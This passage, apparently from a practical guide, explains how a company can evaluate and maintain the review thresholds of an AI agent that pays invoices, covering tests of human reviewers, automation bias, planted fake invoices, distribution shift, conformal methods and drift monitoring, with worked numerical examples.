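Total cost is the main result because the thresholds should minimise it. The other measures show where that cost comes from. The agent's error rate halves partly because it passes more of the difficult cases to the clerks, so the company has to count the clerks' mistakes too. With real data, the company also needs to report the value lost separately, because one missed €20,000 fraud costs as much as ten missed €2,000 frauds.

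The new rule blocks slightly fewer honest suppliers overall but more foreign ones, with 12 wrong blocks instead of 5. That difference could be chance, but the company should still find out why it occurred. The €5,720 saving is also uncertain. It depends on there being 10 bad payments instead of 14, and two equally good rules would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

### How many payments a test needs

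Suppose a company wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of the payments its agent releases are bad. By the 3/n rule used to set the payment cap, 3,000 released payments with no errors support this claim with 95% confidence. The reason is that at a true rate of 0.1%, the chance of finding no errors in that many payments is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the company finds errors, it needs more payments to support the same claim:

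| Errors found | Payments needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

An agent that is good enough can still fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 payments without an error. The company should therefore plan for a larger sample and fix its size in advance. If it restarts the count after every error, even a bad agent will eventually pass.

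The calculation assumes that the company finds every error and that the payments are independent. Three thousand payments to 50 familiar suppliers are weak evidence about new suppliers. A payment made last week also shouldn't count as clean yet, because any fraud may still be undetected.

Comparing two rules takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, a company would need about 47,000 payments under each rule. Ant International's full trial covered about 28 million payments across several businesses. Even so, the 95% interval for the 28% reduction for business payments ran from 11% to 42%. A company that pays a few thousand invoices a year can't measure such differences directly. It needs tests of its own clerks and, as with calibration, pooled data.

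### Measuring the effect of escalation

Comparing losses before and after launch doesn't isolate the effect of human review, because the payments also change. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) analyzes escalation as if it were a medical treatment, comparing how often the person was right on the escalated cases with how often the model would have been right on them.

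If the company has recorded what the agent would have done in each escalated case, it can compare those decisions with the clerk's. Suppose the agent escalates 500 of 10,000 invoices. The clerk gets 480 right, and the agent would have got 450. Escalation raises accuracy on those invoices by 6 percentage points, but accuracy over all 10,000 rises by only 0.3 points. Palomba and colleagues prove that the overall gain always equals the gain on escalated cases times the share escalated. A small overall gain can therefore come from a large gain on the escalated cases.

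If nobody recorded the agent's choices on escalated cases, the company can use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below the threshold. Suppose a review costs €6 and the clerk makes no mistakes. The agent then releases an invoice with an expected loss of €5.90 and escalates one with an expected loss of €6.10. Invoices this close to the threshold are almost equally risky, so a difference in results between the two groups is probably due to the review. If the threshold is right, reviews of invoices near it should save about as much as they cost. If they save much more, the threshold is too high.

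This design assumes that nothing else changes at the cutoff. A fraudster who knows the rule and keeps each invoice just below the cutoff would break that assumption. The result also applies only to cases near the cutoff, where errors are rare. If a clerk cuts the share of bad payments from 0.3% to 0.12%, the company would need about 10,000 payments on each side of the cutoff for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

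Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on one artificial dataset and four real ones, then analysed the most accurate method for each dataset. When the model passed on 10% of cases, people were more accurate than the model on those cases, by about 26 percentage points for photographs in CIFAR-10H and about 30 points for hate-speech posts.

When the model escalated more than 30% of galaxy images, people were less accurate on them than the model would have been. With fewer escalations, the difference was not statistically significant. Escalating 20% of chest X-rays improved accuracy on the escalated cases by about 21 points. The gain was 26 points for male patients, but smaller and not statistically significant for female patients. The discontinuity design rarely showed a statistically significant effect on the real datasets, partly because the test sets were small.

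These datasets included the correct answer for every case. A company that applies either design to payments still has to check whether the clerk's refusals were right, for instance by calling a random sample of the refused suppliers.

### When deferral changes the reviewer

The experiments by Palomba and colleagues used existing human answers. Such tests assume that people judge a case the same way whether or not they know a model has passed it to them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians deciding how to treat patients with acute breathing problems.

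Each clinician first judged three cases without AI. For the next six, a random half of the clinicians saw all of a model's predictions, including wrong ones. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few of the right ones. The table shows how the clinicians did on the conditions where the second group saw that message.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
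|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Mostly wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was not designed to compare these groups.

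Telling a clerk that the agent is unsure might make the clerk more suspicious instead. But if it raised the clerk's miss rate by the same 11 points, each escalated €2,000 invoice with a 2% error probability would cost €4.40 more on average. A company can measure the effect by giving similar test invoices to two groups of clerks and telling only one group that the agent escalated them.

### Reviewers who approve without checking

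Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and to discount evidence against it. In an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI system. They followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased, according to Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues.

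The participants were no more likely to reject bad advice than good advice. The result doesn't show that they approved everything, and an earlier account of the project by EU Policy Lab (2024) even described them as having largely ignored the advice. A clerk who reviews payments the same way adds cost without any benefit.

Other evidence from lending is more encouraging. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which people evaluated loans with an accurate algorithm. Lu explains in an interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (Arizona State University, 2026), that people and the algorithm together did better than either alone. The gains came from a few cases in which evaluators noticed that the algorithm's reasons were inconsistent and corrected it. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse.

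Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a small-business lender's records and found that loan officers added less profit to an AI model's recommendations when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms. The officers added more when they gathered information that is hard to put into numbers.

Automation bias may be weaker in experts than many experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker for experts doing work close to their real jobs.

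But a real job also gives people reasons to stop checking. In the model Dell'Acqua sets out in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less incentive to pay attention as the AI gets better, so a very good system can lead to worse joint results than a weaker one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If approving an invoice takes one click and refusing it takes a form with ten fields, a company should expect too many approvals.

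*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests withholding the recommendation until reviewers have formed a view, then asking them for a reason whether they agree or disagree with it. The company can also check a sample of approvals for signs that the reviewer didn't examine the transaction.

### Planting test cases

The most direct test is to put fake bad invoices in the clerk's queue and count how many the clerk approves. The program that controls payments must recognise the fakes, so that it never pays one.

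A company should plant both easy and difficult cases. In an easy case, the account number on the screen plainly differs from the one on file, so a clerk who approves the invoice probably didn't look. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measures automation bias similarly, by counting how often people follow wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. After adjustment for other differences, the rate was 8.3% for US military cadets at West Point and 18.2% for the general public. Difficult cases, such as a well-forged letter about a change of bank, measure skill and give a better estimate of the miss rate, m. The company should also include genuine invoices that the agent wrongly recommends refusing, to test whether the clerk rejects good payments on the agent's advice.

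Planted cases provide data much faster than real fraud. If the company plants five a week, it takes 18 weeks to collect the 90 or so bad invoices needed to estimate m, and the reviews cost €540. Small samples still give only rough estimates. If a clerk approves 2 of 30 easy fakes, the clerk's true approval rate for them could be between 1% and 22%.

If a clerk reviews 250 invoices a week and 2% of them are bad, adding five fakes a week doubles the number of bad invoices the clerk sees. This may make the clerk more alert than usual, so the test may underestimate m. Fakes that look artificial will also make it underestimate m. The company should tell clerks that it plants cases, but not when.

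### What a falling override rate shows

An override happens when the reviewer rejects the agent's recommendation. If the agent recommends paying every invoice it escalates, the override rate is the share of those invoices that the clerk rejects. Managers may take a fall in this rate as a sign that clerks have stopped checking, or that the agent has improved.

The table shows why the rate alone can't settle this. It assumes that 2% of escalated €2,000 invoices are bad.

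| Situation | Bad payments missed | Good payments refused | Override rate | Expected cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 40% | 3% | 4.1% | €23.76 |
| Clerk checks less carefully | 70% | 1.5% | 2.1% | €34.88 |
| Clerk refuses fewer good payments | 40% | 0.9% | 2.1% | €22.53 |

The override rate halves in both later situations, but the cost rises by €11 in one and falls by €1 in the other. Even at launch, about 70% of overrides are wrong, because good invoices far outnumber bad ones. A target for overrides would encourage clerks to refuse honest suppliers more often.

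The disagreement rate can also stay the same while the reviews improve. In the loan experiment, showing evaluators the algorithm's main reasons did not substantially change how often they disagreed with it but made their disagreements more accurate.

A falling rate is still a good reason to investigate. The company can plant more easy cases, check whether review times have fallen, and call the suppliers behind a random sample of approved invoices. If clerks still catch the planted cases, the falling rate is probably harmless. If they miss more of them, the company should recalculate the review band using the higher miss rate and keep the new band until it has fixed the problem.

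## Keeping the threshold right as payments and fraud change

A review band that works when a company tests it in June may no longer fit by September. The costs c, L and B usually change slowly, but the error probability q can change within days, because it comes from a model of past payments and stays calibrated only while new payments resemble them. Researchers call a difference between a model's training data and the data it now processes a distribution shift.

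### Four kinds of change

The right repair depends on what has changed.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the probabilities | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraud rate | A familiar invoice scam becomes three times as common | Too low for all payments | Multiply the odds |
| The mix of payments | The company buys more from abroad | Wrong where one score covers several types of payment | Weight past payments, or calibrate each type separately |
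| The link between features and fraud | Thieves start hijacking the email accounts of long-standing suppliers | Too low for payments that used to be safe | New outcomes, and usually a retrained model |
| Fraudsters' response to the threshold | Thieves design invoices to score just below it | Too low just below the threshold | Random reviews, and checks that are hard to fake |

Several of these changes can happen at once. For example, the Pix simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues can vary the mix of frauds, the amounts stolen and how fast thieves move the money, all within the same 90 days. The wrong correction can make the probabilities less accurate, so a company should find out which payments have become riskier before it adjusts anything.

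### When fraud becomes more common

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a payment is bad equal the overall odds of fraud times a factor for how much more typical the payment's details are of fraud than of honest payments. If fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before, that factor stays the same, and the company only has to replace the overall odds. With an old fraud rate of r₀ and a new rate of r₁,

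new odds = old odds × [r₁/(1 − r₁)] / [r₀/(1 − r₀)]

If the fraud rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the overall odds of fraud rise by a factor of 3.006. The same factor raises the odds for an invoice scored at 0.2% from 0.002004 to 0.006024, a probability of about 0.6%. The expected loss from paying a €2,000 invoice rises from €4 to €12, so the agent should now spend €6 on a review.

The correction roughly triples small probabilities but multiplies larger ones by less. For example, 30% becomes 56%. The company can get the same decisions by leaving the scores uncorrected and moving the review band from 0.3%–90% to 0.1%–75%.

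The formula for undersampling works the same way, but developers who undersample know how much they changed the fraud rate. Here the company has to estimate the new rate while reports are still coming in. Suppose it has received 20 fraud reports about 10,000 payments made 30 days ago. If about two thirds of reports arrive within 30 days, as at Ant International, it should expect about 30 in the end, a rate of 0.3%. With so few reports, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.18% to 0.47%.

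This correction can remove much of the error if the rate is right. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tested credit models on loans from a later period and found an expected calibration error of 0.071 to 0.081. Refitting the probabilities to outcomes from that period cut the error to between 0.005 and 0.029, which suggests that most of it came from a changed default rate and a distorted scale. A lender could not have made this correction in time, because the outcomes used for the refit were not yet available.

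The correction fails if the extra fraud comes from a new scam. Suppose the rate triples only because thieves have started targeting new accounts. An invoice from a familiar account that scored 0.2% still has a true risk of 0.2%, but the formula raises it to 0.6%. The agent then spends €6 to avoid an expected loss of €4, and it underestimates the risk for new accounts.

### When the mix of payments changes

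A score that was right on average for the old mix of payments can be wrong for the new one. Suppose the company looks at 10,000 past invoices that scored about 0.2%. Nine of the 9,000 domestic invoices and 11 of the 1,000 foreign ones were bad, for an overall rate of 0.2%, matching the score. Now 40% of invoices with this score are foreign.

Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each past payment a weight equal to its type's new share divided by its old share. Each domestic invoice gets a weight of 60/90, or 0.67, and each foreign one gets 40/10, or 4. The weighted number of bad invoices is 9 × 0.67 + 11 × 4 = 50, and the weights add up to 10,000. The error probability for this score is therefore 0.5%, above the 0.3% threshold.

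With only two types, the company would do better to calibrate them separately. It could then release the domestic invoices at 0.1% and review the foreign ones at 1.1%. Weighting is more useful when payments differ in dozens of ways and no single type has enough past cases. The company then estimates the weights with a model trained to distinguish old payments from new ones.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, note that weighting requires the link between a payment's details and its outcome to stay the same, and the weights to be known or very accurate. In tests on toxicity and activity prediction, *KMM-CP* (2026) found that common ways of estimating the weights only partly restored the promised accuracy, although its own matching method came closer.

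Weighting cannot help with a type of payment that the company has never made. If the company starts paying through cryptocurrency exchanges, its records contain no such payments to weight. A few past cases hardly help. If the company had made ten such payments and none were fraudulent, their fraud rate could still be as high as 26%, and large weights would let those ten payments dominate the estimate. The agent should treat a type with so little history like a new payee and send it to a person regardless of its score.

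### When fraud starts to look different

Suppose thieves begin sending invoices from the hijacked email accounts of long-standing suppliers. The mix of invoices hardly changes, but an invoice from a familiar supplier is now more likely to be fraudulent.

Recalibrating the probabilities helps only partly. Suppose 10,000 of these invoices score 0.1%, and 50 of them are now bad. Recalibration correctly raises all their scores to 0.5%, so the agent sends all 10,000 to review at a cost of €60,000. If clerks catch every bad invoice, this prevents €100,000 of losses. But if a retrained model can narrow the 50 frauds down to 500 invoices with a recent change of bank details, reviewing only those costs €3,000 and catches the same fraud.

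Retraining needs examples of the new fraud, which may arrive too late. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the delay before outcomes arrive by the time over which a pattern changes. A ratio of 0.25 is safe because the pattern is still current when the outcomes arrive. At a ratio of 2, another pattern has completely replaced it by then. If fraud reports take six weeks to arrive and a scam is replaced by another within three, retraining on those reports teaches the model about a scam that has ended. A temporary rule, such as calling every supplier whose bank details have changed, works sooner.

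### Fraudsters who learn the threshold

A thief can discover a threshold by sending invoices and seeing which ones the agent pays. Suppose 10,000 invoices score between 0.2% and 0.3%, and the company expects 25 of them to be bad. If thieves add 40 fraudulent invoices designed to score in this range, about 0.65% of the invoices there are bad. The expected loss is then €13 per invoice, but the agent still releases them.

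The company could recalibrate, which would lower the cutoff on the old scores, but the thieves could then keep their invoices below the new cutoff. Random reviews are harder to avoid. If a clerk reviews a random 10% of payments below the threshold and misses 40% of the fraudulent ones in that sample, each fraudulent invoice has a 6% chance of being stopped. A thief who sends ten has a 46% chance of losing at least one, which may expose the rest. The reviews cost an average of 60 cents per payment below the threshold, and the company can also use them to check whether its fraud probabilities for those payments are still right.

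The agent should base its decision partly on details that are hard to fake, such as whether the supplier confirmed the account on a phone number already on file. It should not tell the sender its score or why it held a payment. The limit on total payments to one account also restricts how much a thief can learn from small trial invoices.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods limit an error rate without requiring the model to be accurate or calibrated. But they require past and new cases to be exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same however the cases are reordered. If 1,000 payments are exchangeable, someone who sees them shuffled cannot tell which is the newest. The newest therefore has a 10% chance of being among the 100 most unusual, on any measure of how unusual a payment is.

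Conformal prediction chooses a list of possible labels for each payment. It measures how badly each past payment's correct label fits the model's prediction. For the list to contain the correct label 90% of the time, with 999 past payments, it uses the 900th smallest misfit as the limit. For a new payment, it lists every label whose misfit is within that limit. The list may contain "good", "bad", both or neither. An agent can act when there is one label and escalate when there are two or none.

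A 90% guarantee over all payments means little, because an agent that always answers "good" would meet it. A company can instead require the guarantee separately for good and bad payments. However, stricter guarantees need more reviewers. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) found that most transactions got a single label when the permitted error rate was 10%, but at 1%, one of its models gave both labels to 30% of transactions.

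A separate guarantee for fraud also depends on very few cases. To include the label "bad" for 95% of bad payments, a company needs at least 19 known frauds, and with exactly 19 the most unusual one sets the limit. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Temporal Graph Prototype-conditioned Conformal Prediction for Fraud Detection* that a few confident mistakes can make the limit far too cautious, and that changes in fraud make this worse. Their method, which compares each transaction with related ones nearby in the network, met its target on four fraud datasets and produced fewer ambiguous lists of labels than earlier methods.

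### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the idea from wrong lists to other losses, including money. Let n be the number of past payments with known outcomes, M the largest possible loss on one payment, and α the average loss the company will accept. The method picks the least cautious cutoff for which

(total loss on past payments + M) / (n + 1) ≤ α

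Adding M allows for the possibility that the next payment will be the worst possible.

Suppose the company has 9,999 past payments of €2,000 each and accepts an average fraud loss of €1 per payment. It can use the highest cutoff that would have released no more than four of the fraudulent payments. Those four would have lost €8,000, and counting the next payment as a full €2,000 loss brings the average to €10,000/10,000 = €1. With fewer than 1,999 past payments, no cutoff meets the €1 limit, and the agent has to send every payment to review.

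*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the guarantee is an average over both the past sample and the new payment. A company draws only one past sample, and an unlucky one can make the cutoff too lax. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to keep the share of tumour pixels that a program missed at or below 10%. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many splits exceeded the limit.

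The loss must also never rise as the rule becomes more cautious. Fraud losses meet this condition, because an extra review can't release a payment that the agent would have stopped. Total cost can rise, because each extra review adds €6. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method can fail almost completely when the loss can rise. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee with an extra term of order √(log m / n), where m is the number of cutoffs tried. With 100 cutoffs and 10,000 payments, and ignoring constants, this term is about 2% of the largest loss, or €43 on a €2,000 payment, which is too imprecise for a decision about a €6 review. Conformal risk control can therefore limit fraud losses, but the company still needs the review band to minimise total cost.

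### Adjusting the error rate case by case

When payments are changing, past and new cases are not exchangeable. Adaptive conformal inference, the method that Gibbs and Candès proposed, responds to recent mistakes by changing the error rate it allows:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the long-run target, α(t) is the rate used for case t, and err(t) is 1 if the correct label was missing from the list and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. The table uses a target of 10% and Gibbs and Candès's γ of 0.005.

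| Case | α(t) | Correct label missing? | α(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | yes | 9.55% |
| 2 | 9.55% | no | 9.60% |
| 3 | 9.60% | no | 9.65% |
| 4 | 9.65% | yes | 9.20% |

A mistake lowers α(t) by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the method more cautious. Each correct case raises it by 0.05 points, so nine correct cases cancel one mistake.

Gibbs and Candès prove that this keeps the long-run error rate on target however the data change. After T cases, the average differs from the target by at most

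(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (Tγ)

With the settings above, this falls to one percentage point after about 18,000 cases. They also tested the method on daily stock volatility, aiming for intervals that contained the true value 90% of the time. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed version fell far short of that target for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version stayed close to it. They chose the four stocks in their main results because the fixed version had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version also did well on the other eight they tested.

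Payments need a much lower target, which makes the step size hard to choose. If the target α is 0.2% and the step size γ is 0.005, one fraud released by mistake lowers α(t) from 0.2% to −0.3%. When α(t) is below zero, every payment gets both labels, so the agent escalates everything. Each correct case raises α(t) by only 0.001 percentage points, so the agent would escalate about the next 300 payments. A clerk who reviews 50 a day would need six days to clear them. With a γ of 0.0001, the same mistake lowers α(t) only to 0.19%, but the method then reacts very slowly to a real rise in fraud.

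Later methods avoid choosing one step size. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes one that runs several versions side by side and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) points out that the limits should come from recent cases, although much of the original theory assumes a fixed set. All these updates require the outcome of each case.

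### Late reports and missing outcomes

Fraud reports typically arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). Victims on Pix have 80 days to contest a payment. If the company treats every unreported payment as good in the meantime, then at 500 payments a day the adaptive update would count 15,000 payments as correct in the first 30 days. With α at 0.2% and γ at 0.005, this would raise α(t) to about 15%, and the agent would release almost everything. The company should update α(t) only with payments old enough for most fraud to have been reported, which means the method can't react to a scam that began last week.

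A company usually never learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. Zeimarani and colleagues note that this breaks exchangeability, because the rule determines which outcomes the company sees. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from delay. If delays are unrelated to both the model's decision and the outcome, an estimate of accuracy is out of date but otherwise sound. If delays depend on either, the estimate is biased, and waiting longer won't fix it. The company can correct the bias by releasing or checking a few blocked payments at random.

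A guarantee about the average rate can also hide a very bad week. Suppose the company makes 10,000 payments a week of €2,000 each and limits bad releases to an average of 0.1%. If the rate is 0.05% for 51 weeks and 2.65% in the last, the average for the year is exactly 0.1%. The company loses €10,000 in each of the first 51 weeks and €530,000 in the last.

An average can also hide poor results for one group, so *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) reports accuracy for the worst-served group as well as the average. In *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026), a study of molecules, a method meant to include the correct label 90% of the time did so for only 79% of the rarer class, even without any shift.

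A company can set a separate limit for each group it knows about, but it needs new outcomes to find the others. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a second model to find cases where the old one has become unreliable, and tests this on artificial data in which 10% of cases had shifted. The results improved as the number of newly labelled cases rose from 200 to 5,000.

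### How old can the evidence be?

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past outcomes alone can never show that an agent is safe today. The outcomes of some recent payments are still unknown, and a company's records would be identical whether those payments were all good or all bad. The company therefore has to assume a limit on how fast the error rate can rise.

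Deng's method checks a random share of payments and calculates how high their error rate could plausibly have been. It then adds the assumed rise in the error rate per day (or other period), multiplied by the average age of the checks. If the total is within the company's limit, the agent may approve payments below the cutoff. Otherwise, a person reviews them.

In one example, the error rate limit was 2%, and 6,643 checks had found 85 errors. The true rate could plausibly have been as high as 1.906%, so the agent could approve payments if nothing had changed since the checks. But the checks were 15 days old on average, so a rise of 0.0062 percentage points a day would have been enough to withdraw permission at that cutoff.

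Deng replayed three sets of past transactions to see how much the agent could approve or block by itself. The periods were days for online purchases, hours for card payments, and the dataset's own time steps for cryptocurrency transactions.

| Assumed rise per period, as a share of the limit | Online purchases | Card payments | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
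| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |

The error limits were 2% for online purchases and cryptocurrency and 0.1% for card payments. With a 0.1% limit for all three and no assumed rise, the agent could settle none of the online purchases and 3.4% of the cryptocurrency transactions. In card tests with 10% of payments checked, receiving outcomes seven hours late instead of immediately reduced how often the evidence was sufficient from 25.4% to 2.9% of the time.

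Choosing the assumed rise is the hardest part. In simulations of unsafe agents, the method wrongly gave permission up to 4% of the time when the assumed rise was correct, but up to 61% of the time when it was half the true value. Assuming 1.5 times the true value almost eliminated these mistakes, but the method then recognised safe agents only 1.2% of the time, down from 29.5%. Deng found past data too sparse to determine the rise, so a company should try several values and see which decisions depend on it.

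### Does uncertainty rise when data change?

Models often fail to become less confident when they meet unfamiliar data, so the review band can't be relied on to catch unfamiliar payments by itself. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by training networks on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and testing them on 80 distorted versions of the test set. In the worst quarter of versions, the ordinary network's ECE was at least 0.288. Temperature scaling fitted on clean photographs reduced that figure to 0.180, and averaging ten separately trained networks reduced it to 0.110.

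Their test on advertising data is closer to payments, because the model predicts a fairly rare yes-or-no outcome from a table of details. They simulated change by randomly replacing some of those details. The median ECE was 0.097 for the ordinary model, 0.100 for the averaged models and 0.113 after temperature scaling, so recalibrating on old data made calibration worse.

Newer work confirms that declining doubtful cases also becomes less useful when the data change. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real models with an ideal one that declines its own mistakes first. If the ideal model is right 90% of the time, declining 10% of cases makes it right on all the rest. Real models fell further below this ideal as distortions grew stronger, and also when the test images came from a different hospital. Recalibrating the models'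 confidence scores cannot close this gap if the scores stay in the same order.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear pictures to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest. Leaving out the 10% of cases in which the models were least confident improved accuracy on clear pictures, but this gain disappeared as the cloud thickened, and a measure of distance from the ideal model rose from 0.038 to 0.201. For models trained on satellite images, temperature scaling barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE) under moderate cloud, which was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without. Another method roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear pictures.

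Most accounts departments will face milder changes than heavy cloud, but ordinary changes can be less predictable. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) studied three models that predict clicks on advertisements and found that calibration did not steadily worsen over time. In one test, all three predicted too few clicks on Sunday and Monday and too many by Wednesday. Recalibrating on recent data usually helped when a model was badly calibrated, but it sometimes did harm.

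The molecule study shows the value of fresh outcomes most clearly. The researchers aimed for ranges that contained the true value 90% of the time. The same model's ranges did so 84.1% of the time when the researchers calibrated it on familiar kinds of molecule, and 90.4% when they calibrated it on new kinds like those in the test. For a payment agent, a few hundred recent checked payments may therefore be more useful than a more sophisticated method fitted to last year's payments.

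### Signals that need no outcomes

Companies often monitor changes in scores with the population stability index, or PSI. It groups payments by score and adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

over the groups. A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable, but that can be misleading for an agent with a low threshold.

| Score | Last quarter | This week |
|---|---|---|
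| Below 0.1% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.3% to 1% | 8% | 14% |
| Above 1% | 2% | 6% |

The PSI here is 0.096, which is not a problem under the rule of thumb. But the share of payments scoring above the 0.3% threshold has doubled from 10% to 20%, doubling the clerks' work. The company should track how many payments fall inside the review band each day. It should also track the shares of payments that go to new payees, use changed bank details, belong to types with little history, or score close to the threshold.

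When there are many payments, statistical tests have the opposite weakness and can flag changes too small to matter. With 100,000 payments in each of two months, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions, flags a gap of about 0.6 percentage points. Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express adapted methods from factory quality control to detect changes in large datasets while limiting false alarms (*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, 2025).

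None of these signals can detect the hijacked supplier accounts if the invoices look the same as before. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* notes that such monitors detect changes in payments' details but not in how those details relate to fraud. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) adds that a change during the wait for outcomes makes existing evidence lose value faster. The company therefore needs some early outcomes, and the random reviews described in the previous section provide them within days.

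### When to recalibrate

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) uses a CUSUM chart, which keeps a running total of evidence that the probabilities are wrong. The company chooses a change worth detecting, such as a tripling of the odds of fraud. For each checked payment, the chart adds the logarithm of how many times more likely the outcome would be after that change. If the total falls below zero, the chart resets it to zero.

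For payments scored at 0.2%, each bad one adds about 1.10 to the chart and each good one subtracts about 0.004. If the company checks 1,000 of them and finds the expected two bad payments, the net change is −1.8; with eight, it is +4.8. The company can simulate the chart on calibrated probabilities to find an alarm level that gives, say, one false alarm a year. Clerks miss some bad payments, so the company should allow for their miss rate.

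The alarm shows that something is wrong, but not what. The company can then look at where the errors are:

- If risk has risen by a similar factor across scores and payment types, correct the fraud rate. This needs the least data, because it changes only one number.
- If one type is responsible and its scores still rank payments well, recalibrate that type.
- If bad payments no longer score higher than good ones, retrain the model and use a temporary rule until it is ready.
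- If the errors cluster just below the threshold, add random reviews and checks that are hard to fake.

The company should test any new correction on later payments before using it, as with the original calibration. Updating on a fixed schedule is simpler but depends on timely outcomes. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) includes a policy for loans that recalibrates each period using outcomes from the previous one. A company can't do this every week if fraud reports take months.

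### A fallback that doesn't flood the clerks

The company may have to act before it knows whether fraud has increased. Suppose a signal indicates that the odds of fraud have tripled. For the €2,000 invoice scored at 0.2%, the expected loss is €4 if the signal is false and about €12 if it is true. If the signal has a probability P of being true, the expected loss is about €4 + €8P. A review costs €6, so the company can justify a cautious rule once P is above 25%.

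The agent can't send everything to review. Deng's method sends every case without sufficient evidence to a person, which in the card test averaged 46% of payments. In the busiest 5% of periods, people had to review every payment. A single trigger won't suit every company either. When Deng assumed that risk rose by 10% of the limit per period, automation stopped completely in the three datasets above but stayed at 99% in a fourth, made up of artificial bank-account applications.

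Suppose 40 of the company's invoices normally fall inside the review band each day, and a clerk can review 50. After the signal, the company applies the fraud-rate correction, and 120 invoices fall inside the band. The clerk should still review only 50:

- Keep five reviews for randomly chosen payments, so the company can find out whether the signal was true.
- Use the other 45 for the invoices where a review saves the most, after any that a hard limit sends to the clerk.
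- Delay invoices that aren't due yet, if the clerk will have time for them later.
- Decide the rest without a reviewer, blocking €2,000 invoices with a corrected error probability above 2.9% and releasing those below it.

If the signal points to one type of payment, the correction should apply only to that type. The company can also lower the agent's daily payment limit for a while.

Checking more payments at random provides evidence sooner, but leaves reviewers less time for other cases. In Deng's test on online purchases, where outcomes arrived three days late, people reviewed 23.2% of transactions in total when 10% were checked at random. The total was higher with 5% checked (27.0%), because the agent could approve fewer transactions by itself, and with 30% checked (37.6%), because the random checks took so much time.

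The fallback should expire after a set period, such as two weeks, and the company should extend it only if the random reviews still support it. Otherwise, repeated false alarms could leave the agent permanently more cautious than its costs justify.
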